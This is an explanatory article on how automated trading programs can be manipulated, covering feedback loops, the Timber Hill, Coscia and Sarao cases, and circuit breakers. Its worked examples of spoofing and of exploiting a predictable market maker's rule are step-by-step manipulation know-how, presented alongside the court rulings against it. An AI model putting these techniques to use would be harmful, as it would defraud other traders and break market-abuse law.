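# Deliberate manipulation of interacting automated agents and the circuit breakers against it

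## How trading programs react to one another, and three ways of stopping them

An automated agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts without a person approving each step. Some agents follow a single fixed rule, such as selling a share once its price drops below a certain level. Others run on large language models with access to tools or accounts. When many agents work side by side, each responds to what the others do, and a person who has learned their rules can exploit this. A misleading order or a false headline may make them trade at a loss. It may also start a cascade, in which each agent's reaction sets off reactions by others.

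Financial markets have the longest record of this sort of manipulation and the longest experience with devices meant to limit the damage: trading halts, switches that cut off a single firm, and small delays on orders. Similar devices now appear in proposals for AI agents unrelated to trading.

### The limit order book

Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a public list of unmatched offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Each offer on the list is a limit order. A market order has no stated price and trades immediately against the best offers on the other side. Here is an invented book for a share worth about $100, before and after someone sells 1,500 shares with a market order.

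| Offers | Price | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| to sell | $100.15 | 600 | 600 |
| to sell | $100.10 | 500 | 500 |
| to sell | $100.06 | 300 | 300 |
| to buy | $100.00 | 300 | 0 |
| to buy | $99.95 | 400 | 0 |
| to buy | $99.90 | 500 | 0 |
| to buy | $99.70 | 600 | 300 |
| to buy | $99.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At the start, the highest price anyone offers to pay, the bid, is $100.00, and the lowest price anyone will accept, the ask, is $100.06. The six-cent gap, called the spread, is about normal for a large American company. *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026), from the trading firm Virtu, put the median spread for S&P 500 shares at 6.4 hundredths of a percent in April 2026, excluding the first and last half hour of the trading day.

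The sale uses up the three best offers to buy and half of the fourth. The seller receives $99.89 a share on average, and the bid is now $99.70. Price impact is how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold, here 30 cents for 1,500 shares, or two cents per hundred. But the book has no offers to buy between $99.70 and $99.00. If another 400 shares are then sold, the first 300 trade at $99.70, the last 100 trade at $99.00, and the bid falls by 70 cents. Per hundred shares, that is nearly nine times the impact of the first sale.

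### Who trades, and on what signals

Many of the offers in a real book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker in the example would buy at $100.00, sell at $100.06 and try not to hold many shares in between. High-frequency traders, many of whom are market makers, use programs that send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, usually for a very small profit on each trade. The term has no agreed definition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, wrote in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that a market-making firm that posts offers at many prices may cancel 90% or more of them, often within a second. Much of the book can therefore disappear before a person could read it.

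The programs first take in prices. A market maker's program may widen its spread when prices become volatile, and *Feedback Effects and Changes in the Diversity of Trading Strategies* (Zigrand, Shin and Beunza, 2011), a review for the British government, explained how this alone can feed on itself. With a wider spread, successive trades bounce between a lower bid and a higher ask. The program measures that bouncing as more volatility and widens the spread again. The next large sale will then move the price further, even though nobody has sold in a panic.

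Another signal is order imbalance, a comparison of the shares on offer at the best price on each side. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) computes it, from a buyer's point of view, as

(shares at the bid − shares at the ask) / (shares at the bid + shares at the ask).

In the example both sides start with 300 shares, so the imbalance is zero. If someone adds an offer to sell 900 shares at $100.06, the imbalance becomes (300 − 1,200) / 1,500, or −0.6. *Boltzmann Price* (2025) notes that traders who see more shares for sale than wanted expect the price to fall next. Their programs can act on that expectation before any shares change hands. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) reports evidence that a limit order moves the price about a quarter as much as a market order of the same size. However, a limit order costs little if its owner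 cancels it in time.

Programs also scan the news. In September 2008 a six-year-old story about a reorganisation at United Airlines reached the newsfeeds as if it were new, and a massive sell-off of the company's shares followed. Zigrand and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs respond to headlines quite mechanically. They also describe a feedback loop in which a program sells, the fall in price becomes a headline, and the headline prompts more selling, possibly by the same program.

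### The feedback loop

Suppose some owners in the example have placed stop-loss orders on 400 shares at $99.80. A stop-loss order is an automatic instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. The sale of 1,500 shares lowers the price 30 cents to $99.70, which triggers the stop-loss orders. Selling those 400 shares lowers the price another 70 cents to $99.00, which also triggers any stop-loss orders at $99.50.

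The general rule takes only a few lines. Let the price first fall by an amount *d*, for whatever reason. The programs react by selling, and their sales lower the price by a further *g* × *d*. They react to that fall as well, which adds *g* × *g* × *d*, and so on. The total fall is

*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + *g*³*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*), provided that *g* is below 1.

A quicker way to get the same result is to write the total fall *T* as the first fall *d* plus the programs' reaction to the whole fall, *gT*. Then *T* = *d* + *gT*, so *T* = *d* / (1 − *g*). The loop gain *g* is the further price fall that the programs' reaction causes per unit of initial fall. It equals the amount the programs sell for each unit of fall multiplied by how far each unit sold moves the price. In the stop-loss example, the first round had a gain of 70/30, or about 2.3, mostly because of the gap in the order book.

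For a first fall of 1%, the total fall (in percent of the starting price) builds up like this:

| Loop gain | After 2 falls | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | no limit |

With a gain of 1.1, every fall is larger than the one before, and the formula no longer applies (it would give a meaningless minus 10%). In the early rounds, though, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 look much the same, so someone watching the screen would struggle to tell a bad fall from one that will not stop by itself.

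No real price falls forever, so something outside the formula has to end the fall in the last case. First, the sellers may run out, because each stop-loss order sells only once. Second, buyers may arrive who think the price is absurdly low. They may wait, though, because a falling price can also mean that somebody knows something they don't. Zigrand and colleagues argue that a panic stops once everyone knows that everyone knows a mindless program is behind it. Third, the exchange may halt trading for everyone, or owners may stop their own programs. In the crash of October 1987, funds using portfolio insurance, a formula that sells as prices fall, had meant to sell almost three times as much as they managed to, and it appears that many owners switched their selling programs off on the second afternoon. A frightened owner can also deepen the fall by ordering a program to sell everything.

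Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, measured *g* for one kind of program. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises its investors a fixed multiple of a share's daily return. For example, a fund that promises double might hold 200 in shares, bought with 100 of investors' money and 100 of borrowed money. If the share falls 10%, the holding is worth 180, of which 80 belongs to the investors after debt. The fund should now hold twice 80, or 160, so it must sell 20 around the close of trading, whatever the price. The sale pushes the closing price down, which forces the fund to sell more.

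The gain was between 0.03 and 0.10 for every American share that Zhao examined except MicroStrategy, where it was 0.22. A gain in that lower range adds at most about a tenth to a price move. In South Korea, sixteen funds of this kind on Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix opened on 27 May 2026. Over the following weeks, the gain averaged 0.25 for Samsung and 0.51 for SK Hynix, while another estimate in the same paper gives 0.22 and 0.58. With a gain of 0.51, a 1% push at the close becomes slightly more than 2% under the formula.

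A single fixed gain is a simplification. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derived the same formula for AI agents that manage clients' savings. Simulated rounds of selling closely matched it, with a gain of 0.5 doubling the first move and a gain of 0.95 multiplying it by 19.9. But those simulations assumed that twice the selling moves the price twice as far. In real markets, price impact usually grows more slowly than that, so the gain shrinks as selling increases and most cascades limit themselves. Kohli notes, however, that the gain also rises with volatility. A gain above 1 is therefore more likely to occur temporarily, when a market is thin and volatile, than to persist.

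The speed of the first fall matters too. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which stop-loss orders go off when the price drops a certain percentage below a moving average of recent prices. If the price falls slowly, the average follows it and the gap stays small. A sudden fall of the same size widens the gap before the average can catch up. The fall becomes self-sustaining when the gain exceeds 1, meaning that a small widening of the gap triggers enough selling to widen it further by a larger amount. A market of this kind could therefore absorb a slow decline but collapse after a sudden one of the same size, which a manipulator could exploit.

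### Accidents and attacks

A loss or crash centred on trading programs may be an accident, an attack on one predictable program, or an attack that sets off a cascade. These three cases are easy to confuse.

A price can crash without anyone intending it. On 22 June 2017, a single multimillion-dollar sale on the cryptocurrency exchange GDAX pushed the price of Ethereum down from $317.81 to $224.48. That fall triggered about 800 stop-loss orders and forced sales of holdings bought with borrowed money, and the price fell as low as 10 cents. GDAX investigated and reported no sign of wrongdoing.

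An attack on one predictable program can work without a cascade, even if *g* is zero and the price hardly moves. The attacker finds out how the program responds to a signal, sends that signal, and takes the other side of the bad trade that follows. In the book above, the offer of 900 shares might lead a market maker's program to lower its own selling price from $100.06 to $100.02. If the attacker buys 300 shares at the lower price and then cancels the offer, the attacker gains four cents a share, or $12, at the expense of the program's owner. This is called spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand.

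Traders can also profit from a predictable program without manipulating it. In what the SEC calls order anticipation, a firm works out from public information that a large buyer is in the market and buys first. The SEC distinguishes this from misconduct such as trading on a client's confidential order. The Korean funds are an extreme case. Anyone could calculate most of their closing order from the overnight news, so speculators traded ahead of them in the morning and took the other side at the close. Zhao estimates that the self-reinforcing trading cost holders of the SK Hynix products 17.6% of their initial investment in nine weeks. The model includes no manipulation or collusion, so a rule against manipulation would not have helped the holders.

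In what the SEC calls momentum ignition, a trader sets off a cascade to profit from the price move. The trader first takes a position, for example one that gains if the price falls. The trader then rapidly places and cancels orders, makes some real trades and perhaps spreads a false rumour, to fool other programs into selling or to trigger stop-loss orders. The trader closes the position after the fall. The higher the loop gain, the less of the fall the attacker has to cause. At a gain of 0.9, the attacker causes a fall of 1% and the programs' reactions bring the total to 10%. The SEC thought that little-traded shares might be the most exposed, since a small volume can move their price.

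Prices alone seldom show whether someone triggered a fall deliberately. Zigrand and colleagues describe a series of stop-loss orders at successively lower prices, which either an ordinary sale or a firm hunting for such orders could set off. Prices would then fall in the same way in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence of what the first seller intended and stood to gain. This has kept people arguing over some flash crashes (very fast, deep falls that mostly reverse within minutes or hours), above all the American one of 6 May 2010.

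### Circuit breakers, kill switches and speed bumps

A circuit breaker halts or slows trading for everyone when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The Korea Exchange, for example, suspends trading when its main index falls 8%. During a full halt, no program can sell into the fall, so the loop stops.

A kill switch stops one firm or agent from trading and cancels its open orders. Everyone else keeps trading, and the loop gain falls if the stopped firm or agent was selling, or rises if it was buying.

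A speed bump briefly delays orders before they take effect. This changes who can act first on new information and how quickly one round of reactions follows another, without removing any trader or forbidding any sale.

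## Exploiting a predictable trading program: the Oslo and Coscia cases

An outsider can exploit a predictable trading program with real trades or with fake orders. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, used real trades against a market maker's program in 2007 and 2008, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them of market manipulation. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used large orders that he meant to cancel, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. All three profited from the first reaction of the programs they traded against, so they did not need a cascade.

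### The flaw in Timber Hill's program

Larsen and Veiby did not know each other, but both found the same flaw in a trading program run by Timber Hill, a firm that specialises in automated trading. They traded through online brokers and ended each day without shares. Timber Hill was nearly always their counterparty in three thinly traded companies on the Oslo exchange (Odfjell, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Hafslund). Its program acted as a market maker and usually had both buy and sell orders in the book all day. Information Age reported that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the program was "fairly obvious" once he had traded against it a few times.

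Timber Hill's program raised both its bid and its ask whenever someone bought from it, and lowered both whenever someone sold to it. Market makers have good reason to do this, since a buyer may know something they do not. But according to Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Supreme Court's judgment in the case, the program moved its prices however few shares changed hands, even if most of its offer remained unfilled.

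Suppose the program offers to buy 1,000 shares at 100 kroner and to sell 1,000 at 101, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade. The numbers are invented, but the order of the trades follows the judgment.

| Trader's action | Shares | Price (kroner) | Program's bid / ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1,000 | 101.00 | 100.50 / 101.50 |
| Buy | 10 | 101.50 | 101.00 / 102.00 |
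| Buy | 10 | 102.00 | 101.50 / 102.50 |
| Buy | 10 | 102.50 | 102.00 / 103.00 |
| Buy | 10 | 103.00 | 102.50 / 103.50 |
| Buy | 10 | 103.50 | 103.00 / 104.00 |
| Buy | 10 | 104.00 | 103.50 / 104.50 |
| Sell | 1,000 | 103.50 | 103.00 / 104.00 |
| Sell | 60 | 103.00 | 102.50 / 103.50 |

The trader pays 107,165 kroner and receives 109,680, a gain of 2,515 kroner at Timber Hill's expense. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first 1,000 shares. The six small purchases cost very little and raise the price the trader can get for the large holding. If the program had moved its prices by half a krone per 1,000 shares, those six purchases would have raised them by only three hundredths of a krone, and the same nine trades would have lost about 560 kroner.

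The two men also ran the trick in reverse, selling a large block first and then pushing the price down with small sales. It worked best in shares with few other buyers and sellers, and they had to finish within minutes, before somebody else broke the pattern. Sometimes they lost money. Veiby made 243,000 kroner before commissions in the 42 episodes that prosecutors charged, and Larsen made 156,442 in 30, so each episode brought in between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner on average. (The judgment leaves out the names, but the sums match those in Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*.)

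The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times. On 14 March 2008, Odfjell's share price swung so much that the head of surveillance paused trading in it. The pause stopped everyone from trading the share, although the flaw was in one firm's program. *Robotsaken* ("The robot case"; Kjøde, 2010), a talk at a seminar for securities firms, describes the exchange's inquiry. The exchange examined well over 100 episodes, and in most of them the same three member firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading.

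### Why the Norwegian court acquitted

In October 2010 the Oslo District Court sentenced Veiby to 120 days and Larsen to 90 days, both suspended, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in all. The court believed the traders had made the small trades in the middle only to provoke a reaction from the program. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

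All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The ban covers any trade that is likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a real trade can do that. The judges also found the resulting prices artificial, since they came from the program's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand. It did not matter that these prices lasted only minutes. The European Union's Court of Justice had held in 2011 that an artificial price need not last for any particular time. In that case, a trader had held a share at 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon settled at 80.15 euros.

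The majority acquitted Larsen and Veiby anyway, because Norwegian law exempts conduct that falls within a statute's wording but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, pointed out that an investor who hides a large purchase by splitting it into small orders also gives a misleading picture of demand, and nobody thinks that should be a crime. The court's experts and a number of market participants considered the pair's trading acceptable. Larsen and Veiby had traded openly and given no false information, and they were too small to do much harm. Because they usually left part of each offer untouched, other traders had little reason to think that the share was worth more. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) wrote in its English summary that the defendants had "reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

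Webster also considered that the firm that owns the program may save money by running a simple one and accept that somebody will occasionally work out its rule and profit from it. Webster was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program, but reached this conclusion with some doubt.

Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, thought that the exception should not cover trades whose only purpose was to profit from an artificial price. A human trader who kept losing this way would soon notice and stop, but the program could not correct itself, so the two men could continue for months. Traders who only wanted to expose the flaw could have told the regulator. Tønder added that other people may have suffered too. The head of derivatives in the markets division of the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were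 moving the prices of the bank's own products.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should bear the cost of a bad program. Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices this way, which supports the majority's view that such trading removes a flaw from the market. But the acquittal depended heavily on how little the pair traded. A wealthier trader who took the program's whole offer each time would send other traders a stronger false signal, and the majority's reasoning would protect that trader much less. Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, who prosecuted the case, asked in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012) whether people were now free to manipulate the market as long as a robot was on the other side, and answered that it would depend on the facts of each case.

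### One cycle of Coscia's programs

Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. He told the programmer to make them act as a "decoy", according to Quimbee's case summary for law students, *United States v. Michael Coscia*. One cycle ran roughly as follows, again with invented prices. The highest bid for a contract is 100 and the lowest ask is 101.

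1. The program places a small order to sell 5 contracts at 101. Coscia wants this order to trade.
2. It then places large orders to buy, at 98, 99 and 100. Together they make it look as if many people want the contract.
3. Other programs calculate that the price is about to rise, and one of them buys the 5 contracts at 101.
4. The program cancels the large orders.
5. It now does the reverse, with a small order to buy 5 contracts at 100 and large orders to sell at 103, 102 and 101. Another program sells to Coscia at 100, and the large orders disappear again.

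Coscia has sold at 101 and bought at 100, and holds no position. An honest market maker earns the same gap but has to wait for buyers and sellers, and the price may move in the meantime. Coscia used the large orders to bring them in immediately.

The large orders lasted only milliseconds. The programs cancelled them after a set time, once the small order had traded in full, or once any part of a large order had traded. The programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks and earned about $1.4 million, according to the summary of the evidence in Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree* reports that they cancelled well over 90% of the large orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Coscia over similar trades on a European futures exchange and found that the losers were mostly high-frequency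 traders and others who used automated systems.

### Why programs respond to orders that may be fake

A program that ignored displayed orders would be immune to this method, but it would lose money when large orders were genuine, as many are. Suppose the price falls by four cents on average after a genuine large offer to sell and does not change after a fake one. If one offer in ten is fake, the average fall is 3.6 cents. With a six-cent spread, a market maker normally earns three cents a share by buying below the middle price. If it ignores the offer and keeps its bid unchanged, it will therefore lose an average of 0.6 cents on each share it buys. A competitor that lowers its bid avoids this loss.

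More generally, if a share *s* of the large offers is fake, the average fall is 4 × (1 − *s*) cents, and competing market makers will lower their prices by that amount. This is also what a spoofer gains on each share bought at the lowered price, before costs. The costs include possible fines and the risk that somebody accepts the fake offer. If they come to 3.2 cents a share, spoofing pays until

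4 × (1 − *s*) = 3.2, so *s* = 0.2.

When one offer in five is fake, another spoofer would gain nothing by joining in, and a market maker would still lose by ignoring large offers. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Spoofing therefore survives even though every program's owner has allowed for the average number of fakes. If a higher expected fine raised the cost of spoofing to 3.6 cents, the share of fakes would halve to one in ten. Above four cents, spoofing would stop.

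Honest traders are also worse off. Prices now fall by only 3.2 cents after a genuine offer, so they take longer to reflect what the seller knows. This simplified calculation treats all large offers alike, but real programs can also use an order's position in the book and how long it has been there.

### Which order books can be spoofed

A spoofer has to weigh the likely gain against the risk that the fake order trades. In the earlier example, a fake offer to sell 900 shares let the attacker buy 300 shares for four cents less each, a gain of $12. Suppose that if someone accepts the fake offer, the attacker has to buy back the 900 shares at six cents more each and loses $54. If the attacker earns the $12 either way, the scheme breaks even when the chance that someone accepts the fake offer is 12/54, or about 22%.

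The attacker can lower that chance by placing the order further from the best price. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argue that spoofers usually do this, and that a measure of imbalance at the best prices alone will therefore miss them. They used orders for Bitcoin and Ether on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to train a neural network that predicts how far the price will move in the next second. Its inputs include sums over past limit orders, in which each order has the weight

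*v* × *e*^(−*βt*) × *e*^(−*ηδ*).

Here *v* is the size of the order, *t* the time since it arrived and *δ* its distance from the middle price. The constants *β* and *η* set how quickly an order's weight fades with time and distance. The network receives sums for several values of both constants, so it can learn whether a distant order still matters.

Fabre and Challet then calculated whether a spoofer could expect to gain by placing each new large order over four days, and found that this was true of 31% of them. These orders could have worked as spoofs, but most may have been placed honestly. A surveillance system that flags every order capable of misleading others would therefore raise many false alarms.

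Some shares' prices follow the displayed orders much more closely than others'. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TradeGauntlet* for five American companies on one day in 2012, using the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the three best prices on each side. For Microsoft, whose spread was usually one cent, an imbalance of −0.6 predicted a fall of about 0.29 half-spreads in the next second. For Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were several cents or more, the same imbalance predicted a fall of less than 0.02 half-spreads.

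They also placed large orders in ABIDES, a simulated market whose trading programs they had not instructed to respond to such orders. Orders one price step from the best price moved the middle price by 0.49 half-spreads after five seconds, compared with 0.16 for equally large orders five steps away. Size made much less difference, with the effect rising only from 0.46 to 0.53 when the orders were large enough to shift the imbalance by 0.50 instead of 0.15. In a market like this one, a limit on order size would do little against spoofing unless it was very strict.

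Timber Hill's losses came in thinly traded Norwegian shares, so shares with wide spreads are not necessarily safe, despite what the Nasdaq results might suggest. Many programs compete to set Apple's price, and an average over all of them reveals little about any single one. In a thin market, one program may set the best price on both sides, so an attacker only has to learn that program's rule.

### The legal test of intent to cancel

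The US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) quotes the law as defining spoofing as making a bid or an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud. He appealed, arguing among other things that the definition was too vague to tell traders what was illegal. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his appeal in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) in August 2017 and refused to rehear the case a month later.

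Cancelling an order is legal in itself. The SEC had noted that an honest market maker may cancel 90% or more of its orders, so a rate like Coscia's proves little. Whether an order is spoofing depends on the trader's intention when placing it. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that an honest trader wants the order to trade but may cancel it in response to later events, whereas a spoofer never wants it to trade.

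Coscia's orders also came with conditions, which complicates this distinction. They could trade during the few milliseconds before the program cancelled them, and some did. But one of the conditions for cancelling an order was that the order had begun to trade. A market maker might cancel an offer because the price has moved or because it already holds too many contracts, but it would be strange to cancel one simply because somebody had started to accept it. The court took this design as evidence of Coscia's intent, and the jury had also heard from the programmer who built the program.

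Evidence this clear will not always exist. A trader who cancels orders by hand leaves no such rule behind, and a program that learned to spoof by trial and error might have no author who intended it. Pirrong, a commentator interviewed by The Indiana Lawyer, warned that honest traders may trade less if they fear a spoofing charge over their normal activity. Coscia later asked the US Supreme Court, without success, to consider whether intent alone can turn genuine trading into fraud.

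Prosecutors have brought spoofing charges against quite different operations. Cleary Gottlieb (2017), another law firm, described the case of Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian who pleaded guilty to recruiting traders overseas to place and cancel share orders. Prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing and accused him of helping to cause the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In 2020 the American futures regulator ordered JPMorgan Chase to pay $920 million because its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders over at least eight years.

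The Dodd-Frank definition would not have covered Larsen and Veiby, because they wanted all their orders to trade. Norway's ban depends mainly on the effect of an order or trade, so it can cover manipulation with real trades. But it also covers a good deal of honest trading, and the court had to rely on an unwritten exception. The Dodd-Frank definition avoids that problem by leaving real trades to other laws. Neither approach settles how much protection the owner of a badly written program deserves.

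### A new Norwegian case

Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, has since fined a trader who used orders instead of trades to make other people's programs react. Its decision, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, covers ten days of trading between March 2024 and October 2025, chosen from 46 days with the same pattern. On those ten days the trader placed or changed 4,559 orders that the regulator considered misleading, and traded in the opposite direction 231 times.

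One cycle on 12 August 2024, in shares of the shipping company Eidesvik Offshore, took less than half a minute. From 9:07:19 the trader placed offers to sell at several prices and kept changing them. Other sellers, apparently including at least one program, responded by undercutting them, and the lowest ask fell from 17.96 to 17.78 kroner. At 9:07:39 the trader bought at 17.76, and one second later began cancelling the offers to sell. The purchase was for 4,000 shares, according to *Aktuelle vedtak innen markedsmanipulasjon*, a presentation by two of the regulator's staff (Beichmann and Skaane, 2026).

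The trader then placed rising offers to buy, sold at 18.08 about a minute after the purchase, and cancelled those offers too. The trader made 10,189 kroner in the first 55 minutes of the day with orders placed seconds apart, so Coscia's millisecond speed is evidently not necessary when the other program responds this predictably.

The trader argued that all the orders were genuine and could have traded, and that they had to be changed constantly because programs kept placing orders ahead of them. The trader also cited the 2012 acquittal of Larsen and Veiby. Finanstilsynet replied that Larsen and Veiby had made real trades, while this case concerned orders placed and withdrawn. It added that newer European rules define manipulation more broadly, and that it did not consider this conduct generally accepted in the market.

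Over 19 months, three firms sent the regulator eight reports of suspicious trading, and two brokers questioned the trader directly. The trader continued after these warnings, but sometimes moved the orders to prices where they were unlikely to trade instead of cancelling them. The regulator treated this as the same scheme, but a surveillance rule that counted only cancellations would have missed the moved orders.

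## Navinder Sarao and the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. No news explained the fall. It started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, investigated for almost five months and blamed a huge automated sale in an already volatile market. In 2015 the CFTC and federal prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash with spoof orders.

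Sarao later admitted manipulating the E-mini that day. The evidence that this caused the crash is weak, and a large sale in a thin market explains most of what happened. But nobody can rule out that his fake orders made the market somewhat more fragile beforehand.

### The afternoon in New York time

Most of the clock times below come from the joint staff report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, and from the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) against Sarao. The rest come from the exchange and later studies.

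| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:17 | Sarao's program places large sell orders and keeps them in the book |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling E-mini contracts |
| 2:40 | Sarao cancels the large sell orders |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:44:27 | The E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, drift apart in price |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
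| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| By 2:49 | The E-mini is back up to 1,097, while Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| 2:53:33 | The E-mini and SPY are back in line |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the drop |

### The fund's selling rule

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010). At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A rule like this usually keeps a large seller inconspicuous, because the program sells more slowly when trading is light.

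However, trading volume also rises in a panic. In the three days before 6 May, about 5,900 contracts changed hands per minute during regular hours, based on figures from Kirilenko and colleagues. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. On 6 May, it sold 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and soon tried to resell them, often to one another. For every 1,000 contracts they traded among themselves, the fund's program sold about 90 more in the next minute, even though no new buyer had arrived. The fund's rule thus created feedback through trading volume, much as stop-loss orders do through price.

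### Why the buyers ran out

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day without building up a large position. An intermediary's end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its trading volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from its end-of-day level by no more than 0.5% of volume. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

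The 16 high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. But while the price was falling, longer-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other such investors bought. Most of the difference went to traders who were probably buying E-minis and selling SPY or individual shares at the same time, to profit from any gap between the prices. Their sales carried the fall into the stock market.

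According to Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, this link between the markets failed about a minute before the pause. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, suggest that position limits kept it broken for so long. A trader who keeps buying in one market and selling in the other builds up a large position in each, and the firms that guarantee the trades limit both positions. In an ordinary market, the price gap soon reverses and the trader can unwind. In a one-way fall, the trader reaches the limit and has to stop, however profitable the next trade looks.

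Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what it had held at the start of the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in the high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found almost the same relationship during the fall as on the three days before. For the slower market makers, the relationship did change. On those three earlier days, the 16 high-frequency accounts made 55% of the last 100 sales before the best bid fell, compared with 34% of such sales overall. They were quick to sell to the last buyers at a price before it fell. This does little harm when plenty of other buyers are waiting one price step lower, but on 6 May there were very few.

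### From futures to single shares

Many market makers in shares ran programs that paused automatically after an extreme price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and some firms withdrew altogether. This left some shares with almost no orders except stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at prices far from the market that a market maker posts when it has to quote a price but does not want to trade. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders then traded against these quotes. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, and a share of Apple sold for almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

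The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow lost just under 10%. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a single share after a sharp move, but it applied only on that exchange, so orders went to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. A halt on one exchange can therefore make the fall worse on another. Terrence Duffy, the CME's executive chairman, complained about this rerouting to Congress five days after the crash (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010).

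### What the five-second pause did

The CME had a narrower mechanism called Stop Logic, meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders. If such orders would have moved the E-mini more than six index points, the exchange's computer stopped matching orders for five seconds. During the pause, traders could cancel or change their orders and place new limit orders, but not new market orders. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one at the start of the day.

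On 6 May the chain of stop-loss orders was only two orders long. Sales by several firms took the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062, where the first order sold 150 contracts and pushed the price to 1,058.25. This triggered the second order, which had a stop price of 1,059 and sold another 150 contracts, pushing the price to 1,056. On an average day that week, about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price, so a sale of 150 would not normally have moved the price.

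During the pause no one could sell, so the chain of selling stopped. According to the joint staff report, the pause also gave buyers time to return. When trading resumed, the E-mini started at 1,056.75, barely above its low, and then gained more than 40 points in three minutes. The price rose even though the largest seller, Waddell & Reed, still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the recovery began.

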